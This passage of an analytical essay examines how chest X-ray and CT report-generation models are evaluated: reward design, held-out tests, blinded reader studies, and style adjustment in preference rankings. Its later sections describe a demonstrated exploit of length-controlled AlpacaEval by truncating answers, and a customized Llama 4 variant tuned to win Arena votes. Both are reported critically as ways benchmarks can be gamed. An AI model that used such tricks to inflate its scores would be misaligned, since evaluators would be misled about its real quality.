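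The supplied diagnoses also showed the model which findings the local radiologist had chosen to mention, so some of the increase comes from matching reporting convention. The sample is also tiny. Still, this kind of intervention is more informative than another comparison of scores at the home hospital and at other hospitals, because it changes one suspected cause and keeps the images and references the same.

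### UniRG-CXR and its reward

Microsoft researchers built a model specifically to avoid learning one hospital's style. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning, the usual training on reference texts, makes models prone to "overfitting to superficial boilerplate patterns". They therefore follow it with reinforcement learning that rewards better scores on clinical metrics. According to Microsoft's project summary, *UniRG*, the resulting model can "move beyond dataset-specific reporting patterns".

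The model, UniRG-CXR, starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The team first fine-tuned it on the training reports of all four collections. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 16 reports for each X-ray, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The reward at first is

reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × CheXbert similarity + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

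After one pass through the data, the team adds a term based on CheXprompt, a metric in which a language model counts the report's errors:

0.5 × 1 / (number of errors + 1)

Removing a report's only error raises this term from 0.25 to 0.5, while cutting five errors to four raises it by less than 0.02. The term therefore rewards perfecting a nearly correct report more than improving a bad one. The team also penalises the model for drifting too far from its behaviour at the end of the first pass.

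The reward takes its weights from RadCliQ and includes all of that metric's components except BLEU. A high RadCliQ ranking therefore shows that the training improved what it was optimizing, which is weaker evidence than a good result on an independent measure. Liu and colleagues point out that RaTEScore also improved, although they did not reward it. But RaTEScore compares medical terms, much as RadGraph F1 does, so some improvement was to be expected.

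Style can also affect the reward considerably, because BERTScore and RadGraph F1 make up about three quarters of its initial weight and both are sensitive to wording. The team acknowledges that wording affects RadGraph F1 when explaining an experiment on MIMIC-CXR that compared the two kinds of training.

| Training on MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
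| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Both | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning only on RadGraph F1 and, as a result, by a small margin on RadCliQ. Liu and colleagues suggest that RadGraph is more sensitive to specific phrasing, which supervised training captures more directly. If so, a reward that gives RadGraph F1 the largest weight encourages the model to match the phrasing of the training hospitals.

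In another comparison, the team used a language model's judgement as the reward. The resulting model scored only 0.77 on 1/RadCliQ on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 1.23 for UniRG-CXR. The team takes this as support for its own reward, but a model trained for a different goal would probably score worse on RadCliQ even if its reports were just as correct.

An outdated report in the right style can score almost as well on RadCliQ as reports from some models. For patients with earlier X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, the team scored the previous report as if it described the new image. Where the disease had progressed, these old reports scored 0.82, while GPT-5 and MedGemma scored 0.85 and UniRG-CXR scored 1.26. The old reports can't describe the progression, but they share many unchanged findings with the new ones, so style doesn't account for all of the 0.82.

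### Two sources held out of training

On the ReXrank leaderboard, UniRG-CXR beat the previous best model by more than 50% on ReXGradient and IU X-ray. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of strong generalization, but the model had trained on other reports from both sources. They separately ran a proper outside test on two datasets excluded from training: IU X-ray and a private collection of 11,815 American studies.

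| Model | IU X-ray, 1/RadCliQ | Private data, 1/RadCliQ | Private data, BERTScore | Private data, CheXbert similarity | Private data, RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 1.11 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 19.5 |
| MedGemma | 1.48 | 0.92 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 15.4 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 0.89 | 41.7 | 45.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.76 | 33.5 | 41.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 30.7 | 37.5 | 12.4 |

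UniRG-CXR leads on every measure. Its lead of almost 7 points in CheXbert similarity is the best sign that it also reports findings more accurately, because the team computed this score from the 14 disease labels, which depend little on wording. It also had the best overall F1 results for individual conditions in the private data.

The lead on IU X-ray looks large partly because the scores are inverses of RadCliQ, and taking the inverse stretches differences between good scores. Jeong and colleagues avoided the inverse because it becomes unstable when RadCliQ approaches zero. The lead over MedGemma is 0.53 on IU X-ray and 0.19 on the private data when measured with the inverse, but about 0.18 and 0.19 when converted back to RadCliQ.

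All five models also score much higher on IU X-ray than on the private data. UniRG-CXR scores higher on IU X-ray than on MIMIC-CXR, which it was trained on, even though its developers excluded IU X-ray from training. The IU X-ray cases must be easier to score well on, and a developer who reported only that test could claim that the model performs better at a new hospital.

These results show that UniRG-CXR performs better on held-out sources than the four models it was compared with. They don't show that reinforcement learning was the reason, because the held-out tests didn't include a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. If the claim about boilerplate is right, that version would lose more of its score on the held-out sources than the finished model does. Without that comparison, the varied training data could explain the result just as well, because reports from more than 80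 institutions would expose a model to many ways of writing "no effusion" under either training method.

### Four radiologists and a different order

Liu and colleagues also had four board-certified radiologists rate reports by four of the models. Two of the radiologists were from the United States, one was from Canada and one was from India. They saw the current X-ray, any earlier one and the clinical context, and gave scores from 1 to 5. They judged each report against the image, so resembling a reference report did not in itself raise a score.

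| Model | Overall | Completeness | Factual accuracy | Total errors | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 3.98 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.54 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR also ranks first here, with a clear lead in factual accuracy. The other models rank in the reverse of their RadCliQ order on the private data. GPT-5 moves from last to second, and MedGemma from second to last. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is zero.

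Style is a plausible reason, because GPT-5 is a general model and probably had far less training than the others to write like these hospitals' radiologists. A reference-based metric penalises it for differences in style, while a radiologist looking at the image has less reason to. The size of the gaps also fits this explanation, since GPT-5's RadCliQ score on the private data is far below UniRG-CXR's but its overall rating is only 0.15 lower.

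GPT-5's advantage over MedVersa and MedGemma, however, lies mainly in completeness. The ratings don't show that it reads X-rays more accurately, since it has the lowest score for factual accuracy and made a larger number of significant false findings than MedVersa. Its last place on factual accuracy is uncertain, though, because it trails MedGemma by only 0.04 points and made slightly fewer significant false findings than MedGemma did.

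The comparison has other weaknesses. The published error rates are all multiples of 1/120, which suggests 120 ratings per model, or 30 X-rays if every radiologist rated every report. The average correlation between the radiologists' ratings was only 0.54. The rated X-rays came from Stanford, while the automatic scores above were for X-rays from other sources, so the difference in cases may explain part of the reversal. On MIMIC-CXR patients with no earlier X-ray, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than MedGemma on 1/RadCliQ, 0.79 to 0.74.

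UniRG-CXR was also trained on Stanford's reports, so the ratings don't test it at an unfamiliar hospital. That training may even have led the model to leave out some content. Delbrouck and colleagues note that the Stanford collection consists mostly of impressions and often lacks a findings section. In one rated example, UniRG-CXR wrote just two numbered lines, about a small right effusion and an opacity in the right lung. An American radiologist listed many omissions, including an enlarged heart, a left effusion and a feeding tube. The model seems to have learned this terse format from Stanford's impressions, although it may also have failed to detect the missing findings.

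The same radiologist listed "No pneumothorax" among the clinically significant omissions. In a department that reports only abnormalities, leaving it out would be acceptable. Error counts by human readers can therefore also depend on reporting convention, even when the readers can see the image.

### The same images reported at two hospitals

To separate the causes of a fall, researchers need radiologists from two hospitals to report on the same images. Let S(x, y) be a model's average score on images from hospital x, with references by radiologists from hospital y. If the model trained at hospital A, its fall at hospital B is

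S(A, A) − S(B, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]

To measure S(B, A), A's radiologists must report on B's images. The left-hand brackets compare two sets of images whose reference reports come from one department, so they contain the effects of patients, scanners and disease mix. The right-hand brackets compare two departments' reports on the same images, so they contain the effects of wording, convention and judgement. An ordinary test at another hospital measures only the sum of these two differences.

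Researchers could apply the same design to a fine-tuning gain. They would score MedGemma before and after tuning it on Boston reports, using one set of X-rays that has reference reports from both Boston and another hospital. Suppose the score rose 8.4 points against the Boston references and 2 points against the others. Because the X-rays are the same, the 6.4-point difference would depend on something particular to Boston's radiologists. The remaining 2 points could reflect better content, but they could also include habits that the two hospitals share.

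Each image would need at least two reports from each hospital, because radiologists at the same hospital also disagree. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report and corrected what they thought was wrong. Two or more of them agreed on a correction in only 14.6% of the original reports and 20.0% of the AI-generated ones. A difference between hospitals means little unless it exceeds the difference between two radiologists in the same department. To separate wording from judgement, researchers could repeat the analysis on the images for which both hospitals reported the same findings.

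No published study seems to have made this comparison for a report-writing model before and after fine-tuning. The closest is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), in which 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries interpreted 50,312 Stanford X-rays. *CheXthought* compares their findings with those in the original Stanford reports. The table gives the share of the original findings that the new readers also mentioned, and how well the new readers agreed with one another (Fleiss' κ, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

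| Finding | Stanford findings also mentioned | Agreement among new readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 82.5% | 0.90 |
| Enlarged heart | 74.1% | 0.89 |
| Pneumothorax | 55.4% | 0.92 |
| Consolidation | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| Pneumonia | 37.4% | 0.30 |
| No abnormality | 40.4% | 0.71 |

The two columns use different measures, but they differ sharply for pneumothorax. The new readers agreed almost perfectly with one another, yet mentioned only about half of the cases in the Stanford reports. The original radiologists may have known more about the patient, such as a recent procedure that made a pneumothorax likely. A model trained on their reports would learn to mention findings that outside readers often don't mention when they look at the same image.

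The low figure for normal images could partly reflect the task. The readers had to describe their reasoning aloud as fully as possible, which encouraged them to mention minor findings that a busy radiologist would leave out. Their transcripts have a median length of 117 words and aren't ordinary reports. The readers also came from many countries rather than from a second department with its own conventions.

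Sharma and colleagues didn't use these readings to score a report-writing model before and after fine-tuning. But the Stanford images and reports are public, so a second department could write routine reports on a few hundred of the images, and researchers could score existing models against both sets of reports.

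## Blinded reader studies

Doctors can also judge reports directly, without a reference, as four radiologists did for UniRG-CXR's reports. In a blinded study, the readers aren't told who or what wrote each report, so they can't favour a colleague or mark down a machine on principle. But the writing style can still affect their ratings. A reader who dislikes long reports will rate them lower, and one who knows how chatbots write may recognise the phrasing. If fine-tuning makes a model write like the readers' own department, its ratings can rise even though it finds nothing new in the image.

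### Guessing the source

Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, tested how well radiologists can tell AI-written impressions from human-written ones. A radiologist reported on 25 chest X-rays, and GPT-4 wrote three impressions for each: one from the image, one from the radiologist's findings and one from both. Four radiologists rated every impression on four scales, for a maximum of 20 points, and guessed whether it was AI-written.

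| Impression | Average rating | Guessed to be AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from the image | 10.97 | 87% |
| GPT-4, from the findings | 16.95 | 61% |
| GPT-4, from both | 15.54 | 63% |
| Radiologist | 18.47 | 13% |

Impressions that the readers took for human scored 18.11 on average, and those they took for AI scored 13.41. Ziegelmayer and colleagues attribute this gap to bias against text that looks machine-written. But about half of the impressions taken for human were the radiologist's, while many of those taken for AI were the weak ones that GPT-4 wrote from the image. If the readers had given each kind of impression its average rating regardless of who they thought wrote it, the gap would still have been 2.6 points.

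The other 2.1 points are a difference between impressions of the same kind. They may reflect prejudice, or the readers may have guessed "AI" because an impression was poor, and the ratings fit either explanation. *Evaluation of GPT-4 for chest X-ray impression generation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, described the link in the second way, with readers perceiving highly rated impressions as human-written.

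A shared template doesn't hide a report's source. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026) mixed 104 lumbar spine MRI reports by radiologists with 21 by ChatGPT-4o, all in the same structured format. Five doctors who had never worked at the hospital rated the reports and guessed their source.

| Reader | AI reports guessed to be AI (of 21) | Radiologists' reports guessed to be AI (of 104) | Correct guesses |
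|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 14 | 8 | 88.0% |
| Resident 1 | 3 | 25 | 65.6% |
| Resident 2 | 14 | 0 | 94.4% |
| General practitioner | 17 | 39 | 65.6% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 19 | 25 | 78.4% |

The last column is misleading, because a reader who always answered "human" would have been right 83.2% of the time. The first two columns show that four of the five readers suspected the AI reports far more often than the radiologists' reports. The general practitioner and the surgeon missed only four and two of the 21 AI reports, fewer than any other reader, though they also wrongly suspected many human reports. Zanardo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that non-specialists in particular mistook AI reports for human ones.

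Resident 1 thought 18 of the 21 AI reports were written by humans, but gave their findings sections a median rating of 2 out of 5, compared with 5 for the radiologists' reports. Suspicion of AI can hardly explain such low ratings, so the resident must have disliked something in the text, possibly thin content as well as style. ChatGPT had no images and worked from scenarios written by the researchers, so the two sets of reports described different cases. The readers saw no images either, and judged accuracy by whether a report was coherent and detailed.

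Fine-tuning can remove the stylistic clues that distinguish a model's reports from published ones. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first on the Boston and Stanford collections and then on 11,156 X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals. The last stage was partly meant to adapt the model's writing style. Five radiologists then read reports on 300 other X-rays from those hospitals and were asked to ignore whether the content was correct. They had trouble telling the tuned model's reports from the published ones, but easily picked out those by the untuned model and by ChatGPT-4o.

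The same radiologists gave the tuned model 3.22 out of 5 for quality, compared with 1.57 for the untuned model and 1.70 for ChatGPT-4o. They rated each report against the published one, so matching its style may have raised the score, much as it does with a reference-based metric. The content probably improved too, since the model had trained on nearly 400,000 images and a separate classifier supplied it with diagnoses. The team had kept the version from before the last training stage, and ratings of that version would have shown how much the Chinese reports alone added.

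In a second experiment by the same team, junior radiologists who edited the tuned model's drafts got higher quality ratings than those who wrote their own reports (4.36 against 4.12). They also diagnosed pneumonia in more patients (52.4% against 36.1%). Bai and colleagues say the drafts gave the juniors more confidence, for example to write "bilateral bronchitis" instead of "possible bilateral bronchitis". But dropping "possible" changes the content. Both groups read the same 296 X-rays, so for at least 16% of the patients, one of the two reports was wrong about pneumonia, and the higher ratings don't show which one.

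### Three impressions of the same CT scan

Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, kept more of the content fixed. They took 200 CT reports from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, 50 by each of four abdominal radiologists, and had two models write new impressions. One was a commercial product from Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of the same radiologists' earlier reports. The other was GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model given a detailed prompt on how to write impressions but no examples. Both received the radiologist's findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol.

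Ten doctors judged the three impressions for each case without knowing their source. The four original radiologists each judged their own 50 cases, at least six months after the most recent scan. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each, so 40 cases had two readers in each group. The readers rated each impression from 1 to 3 and then chose the one they preferred. The paper reports the differences between the vote shares, and the shares in the table are calculated from those differences.

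| Readers and measure | Original radiologist | Fine-tuned model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original radiologists:** preferred | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4% |
| Completeness | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Correctness | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Conciseness | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| **Independent radiologists:** preferred | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Completeness | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
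| Conciseness | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| **Oncologists:** preferred | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| Clarity | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| Clinical utility | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |

Both groups of radiologists strongly preferred the radiologists' original impressions and the fine-tuned model's to the general model's. Yet they rated all three almost equally correct, and the general model's slightly more complete. Only conciseness differed greatly. The general model's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists' and 34 for the fine-tuned model's, and contained about six separate items, compared with three in the others. If these counts are roughly normally distributed, a general-model impression would have more items than a radiologist's in about 19 of 20 pairs. Readers who saw the three side by side could therefore usually have identified the general model's impression without relying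 on its wording.

The readers' comments are consistent with this. Readers explained 150 of their 680 choices, and half of these comments concerned the level of detail. Another 24% were about clarity, specificity or prioritization, and 12% were about recommendations or clinical inference. Factual mistakes are not among the named themes, although the remaining 14% may include comments about them.

Ratings of possible harm were low throughout, and the radiologists' ratings did not differ significantly between the general model's impressions and the others. The independent radiologists rated the extent of possible harm slightly higher for the fine-tuned model than for the original radiologists (1.21 against 1.12 on a scale from 1 to 3), but with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance. The oncologists thought the general model's impressions were slightly less likely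 to cause serious harm than either of the others.

The equal ratings for correctness may be weak evidence that the impressions were equally correct. Agreement between readers, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.03 for correctness among the independent radiologists and −0.09 for clinical utility among the oncologists, so neither was distinguishable from chance. This is partly because nearly every impression got the top mark, and when ratings hardly vary, a few disagreements are enough to bring α down to zero. The readers may therefore have agreed that most impressions were correct but disagreed about which ones weren't. For conciseness, where the impressions clearly differed, α was 0.67.

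Two oncologists preferred the same impression about half the time, when chance would give about a third (α = 0.29). This suggests that the oncologists did have preferences, but that these varied by patient and cancelled out in the total. The estimate of α is based on 40 cases and could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50.

Several of the paper's authors work or have worked for Rad AI, which funded the study, although the authors state that the company had no role in the clinical scoring. The design also favoured the company's fine-tuned model, which had been trained on impressions by the same radiologists whose reports it was completing, while GPT-4.1 had been given none of their impressions. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting might have changed the result. Sorin and colleagues' experiments with example reports suggest that a few impressions in the prompt would have brought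 GPT-4.1 much closer to the house style.

The models also differ in ways other than fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after measurement. Still, it shows how much the size of a gain can depend on who votes. The fine-tuned model led the general one by 39.5 points among the original radiologists, 30.0 among the independent ones and 2.1 among the oncologists.

### Radiologists and the doctors they write for

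Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in an earlier study, *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*. They gave GPT-4 the findings from 50 chest X-ray reports and asked it to write an impression for each. Three radiologists rated the human impressions as more coherent, comprehensive and factually consistent than GPT-4's, and less harmful. Two referring physicians, who order scans and act on the reports, rated GPT-4's impressions as more coherent and less harmful.

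Length is an unlikely explanation here, because the prompt asked for a "short one-line impression". The evaluators marked GPT-4 down for unsupported statements, missing information and a false air of certainty, among other things. A radiologist may be quicker to notice that the findings don't support a confident sentence, while a referring physician may find the sentence clear. If so, the radiologists' ratings are the better guide to content. But Ziegelmayer and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues don't make clear whether the readers were blinded, so the radiologists may also have been defending their own profession's work.

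Doctors outside radiology don't always favour the general model. In the spine study, the general practitioner and the surgeon both found the radiologists' reports easier to understand, with median scores of 4 and 5 against 3 for ChatGPT's. The result may differ because these were whole reports on different cases. Each of these studies also had only two or three such doctors, so one reader's taste could account for much of the difference.

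### Preferences in two countries

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flamingo model on American reports from MIMIC-CXR and on reports from an Indian hospital group to create Flamingo-CXR. Sixteen radiologists in India saw each X-ray with the model's report and the original in random order. They judged the model's report at least as good as the original in 43% of the American cases and 60% of the Indian ones.

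All the readers worked in India, so they may have been more familiar with the Indian format. But the model had learned each source's style, and the two reports in a pair would have followed much the same conventions. Preferring the Indian format would not by itself lead readers to favour the model's report over the original.

The readers' error counts suggest that the reports differed in content. In a separate task, the readers saw one report at a time with the X-ray and marked every passage they disagreed with. On abnormal American cases, they found 0.41 errors per model report and 0.13 per original radiologist's report. On abnormal Indian cases, they found 0.12 per model report and 0.15 per original. The model's reports were therefore more popular where they were also more accurate relative to the originals.

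The team then replaced the marked passages with the readers' corrections and had other radiologists compare the result with the original report. Among the Indian cases that had needed a correction, the share of reports that at least one of two radiologists judged as good as the original or better rose from 63% to 80%. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the share didn't rise further partly because some edits replaced a whole sentence with a single word, such as "Cardiomegaly". These edits made the reports more correct but unnatural to read, and the radiologists may have marked them down for it.

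Google's next model, Med-Gemini, shows an even larger difference between the two countries. Its training data included *MIMIC-CXR* but not the Indian reports. According to *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, Med-Gemini's reports were as good as the originals or better in 48% of the American cases and 75% of the Indian ones. The readers, four in India and one in the United States, judged mainly whether each report would lead to the right treatment.

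| Source | Normal cases | Abnormal cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 57% | 43% | 48% |
| Indian hospitals | 96% | 65% | 75% |

A larger share of normal cases can't explain the difference. The percentages imply that about a third of the cases were normal in both samples, and the Indian figures are higher for both normal and abnormal cases. Imitation of the Indian house style can't explain it either, because Med-Gemini hadn't learned that style. The difference may instead come from the original reports used for comparison. Tanno and colleagues describe the Indian reports as less detailed and more templated than those in MIMIC-CXR, and the rating scheme gave credit to the report that captured more relevant findings. A model trained to write fuller American reports could therefore beat a terse original without reading Indian X-rays any better than those from Boston.

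A preference rate thus depends on the original reports as well as on the model and the readers. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026) gives higher rates for MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, 68% for normal cases and 49% for abnormal ones, and concludes that MedGemma does better than Med-Gemini. But different readers judged the two models, and the figures appear to come from the evaluation in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, in which the only reader knew which report the model had written.

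### Brevity as part of quality

Radiologists could fairly object to treating brevity as just style. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (2024) describes the impression as the section that most influences a consulting physician's decisions. Deciding what to leave out of it and what to put first takes medical judgement, so a model that has learned to do this has learned more than style.

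The word counts in Phadke and colleagues' study support this objection. Dividing words by items gives about 12 words per item for the general model, 11 for the fine-tuned model and 14 for the radiologists. The general model listed twice as many items but wasn't wordier about each one. The radiologists mainly disliked which items it chose to include, and that is a matter of reporting convention.

But this doesn't show that the shorter selection was better for patients. The oncologists, who act on these impressions, rated all three kinds equally useful and the longest ones clearest. They were reading without time pressure, though, and cancer specialists who follow a patient for years may want to know about small findings that an emergency doctor has no time for. The study had only three oncologists, and they didn't agree on what was useful, so it can't rule out a benefit from brevity.

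A more direct test would measure what doctors do with the text. Researchers could give each doctor a short or a long impression of the same case, allow a minute to read it, and then ask for the next step in treatment. If the short version led to more correct decisions, brevity would count as part of quality, regardless of which version readers said they preferred.

Even then, a hospital might get it without fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues obtained one-line impressions just by asking for them. In a fair comparison, researchers would prompt the general model to list at most three items, in order of urgency, and credit fine-tuning only with the lead that remained.

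### Ways to keep style out of the ratings

The simplest improvement is to ask readers separate questions about diagnostic performance and clinical acceptability. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* treats these as different dimensions, and a report can do well on one and badly on the other. Readers can assess diagnostic performance by counting errors against the image, as Tanno and colleagues' readers did.

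Error counts need careful rules, however. Tanno and colleagues' readers marked passages in the reports, so they couldn't mark findings that a report left out, and a model could lower its count just by writing less. The readers also saw only the current image, so they could mark a correct comparison with an earlier X-ray as an error. This probably counted against the original radiologists more than against the model. To avoid both problems, researchers could have readers list the important findings before they see any report, and give them the earlier images and patient history that the original radiologist had.

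Readers from other hospitals have no attachment to the local style. In Phadke and colleagues' study, the original radiologists favoured their own impressions over the fine-tuned model's by 9 points, while independent radiologists had no such preference. The fine-tuned model's lead over the general one was 9.5 points smaller among the independent radiologists. This 9.5-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the original radiologists' preference for their own style added to the lead. Using independent readers doesn't fully remove the effect of style, because radiologists across a country may share a preference for short impressions.

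Researchers could rewrite all the outputs in one style before anyone rates them, which none of these studies did. A language model would give every impression the same layout and vocabulary, and a clinician would check that it hadn't added or dropped any findings. If the fine-tuned model's 30-point lead among independent radiologists then fell to 10, wording and layout would account for about 20 points of the original lead.

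Rewriting alone wouldn't hide the general model's longer lists, so researchers could also test a version that cuts every impression after its third item. Each model's own ordering would then determine what stayed, and no rewriter would have to decide which findings matter. After the cut, the general model's ratings should rise if it lists the important findings first, but its completeness ratings should fall if it lists them later, because they would be removed.

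Readers should also guess the source of each text after rating it. Each source should supply the same number of texts so that the guesses are easy to interpret. If readers guess no better than chance, the rewriting has removed the clues to the source. If they can still identify the source, researchers can compare ratings of texts from different sources that the same reader took for human. This would limit the effect of prejudice against AI, though a reader may still dislike a text's style without suspecting a machine, as Resident 1 may have done.

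## Preference votes with style adjusted for statistically

Researchers can collect people's votes on the original texts and then estimate how much style contributed to them, instead of rewriting the texts before people compare them. The method comes from rankings of chat assistants, where people often vote for the longer or more heavily formatted of two answers.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor writes a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model has a strength β, and the probability that model A wins a vote against model B is

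P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter. On the published scale, one unit of β is about 174 points, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them.

In August 2024, the researchers who ran the site began to publish a second ranking that adjusts for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds one term to the formula for each measured difference in style:

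P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each starts as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the counts for the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program then rescales the four differences to a common spread. Each coefficient γ measures how strongly voters favour a feature. The program estimates the γs and βs together, but the adjusted ranking uses only the βs, so it predicts how the votes would go if the two answers had the same length and formatting.

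In an invented example of how a lead can shrink, voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. For simplicity, A's answer is always either one standard deviation longer than B's (z = 1) or one shorter (z = −1).

| Battles | Number | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 520 | 65% |
| A's answer is shorter | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 610 | 61% |

Without adjustment, A's lead is ln(610/390) = 0.45, or 78 points. With a term for length, β now stands for A's lead over B, and the two kinds of battle give two equations:

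β + γ = ln(65/35) = 0.62

β − γ = ln(45/55) = −0.20

The solution is β = 0.21 and γ = 0.41. A's adjusted lead is 36 points, less than half its raw lead, and its expected win rate at equal length is 55%.

This calculation is possible only because A sometimes wrote the shorter answer. If A's answers had always been longer, we would have only the first equation, and any split of 0.62 between β and γ would fit the votes equally well. The program would have to estimate γ from battles between other models and assume that length mattered just as much in those.

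### The first adjusted rankings

LMSYS found that length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of votes. This advantage is small in a single vote, but it equals 43 rating points, enough to reorder models with similar ratings. The table shows how some ranks changed. Several models could share a rank.

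| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, and adjusting for length alone moved it up only two, even though length has the largest coefficient. Long answers usually contain more formatting, so when the formula leaves out length, the formatting coefficients include part of its effect. The coefficient for lists, for example, rises from 0.031 to 0.111. A single coefficient is therefore weak evidence of how voters would respond if only that feature changed.

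A few months earlier, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had made a similar adjustment for an LLM judge. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The score is the model's win rate. The team fitted

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

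The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the team set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions.

To test the adjustment, models were asked to be as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. With length control, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a real increase is modest (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena had no style adjustment at that time, so its ranking included voters' preference for long answers. The higher correlation shows that the judge's ranking moved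 closer to voters' preferences, but not that it became a better measure of correctness.

Dubois and colleagues also showed how to cheat the adjustment. They cut nearly all of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the remaining full-length answers were all good, the formula predicted that the model would do well at equal length, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The method assumes that answers that match the baseline's length are typical of the model. That assumption can also fail without cheating, for instance if a model writes at length only when it knows the subject well.

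### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high rank on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version", not the one that the public could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the ranks:

| Version | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental, without style control | 2 |
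| Experimental, with style control | 5 |
| Standard, a few days later | 32 |

LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no rule specifically forbade testing such versions, and Meta replied that it experimented with many variants.

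The gap between the two versions resembles a fine-tuning gain, because one is a customized form of the other. Controlling for style narrowed the gap of about 30 places by only three. Ranks exaggerate the difference, since many models had nearly the same score. Still, either the customized version also gave better answers, or much of its appeal came from features that the four style terms didn't measure.

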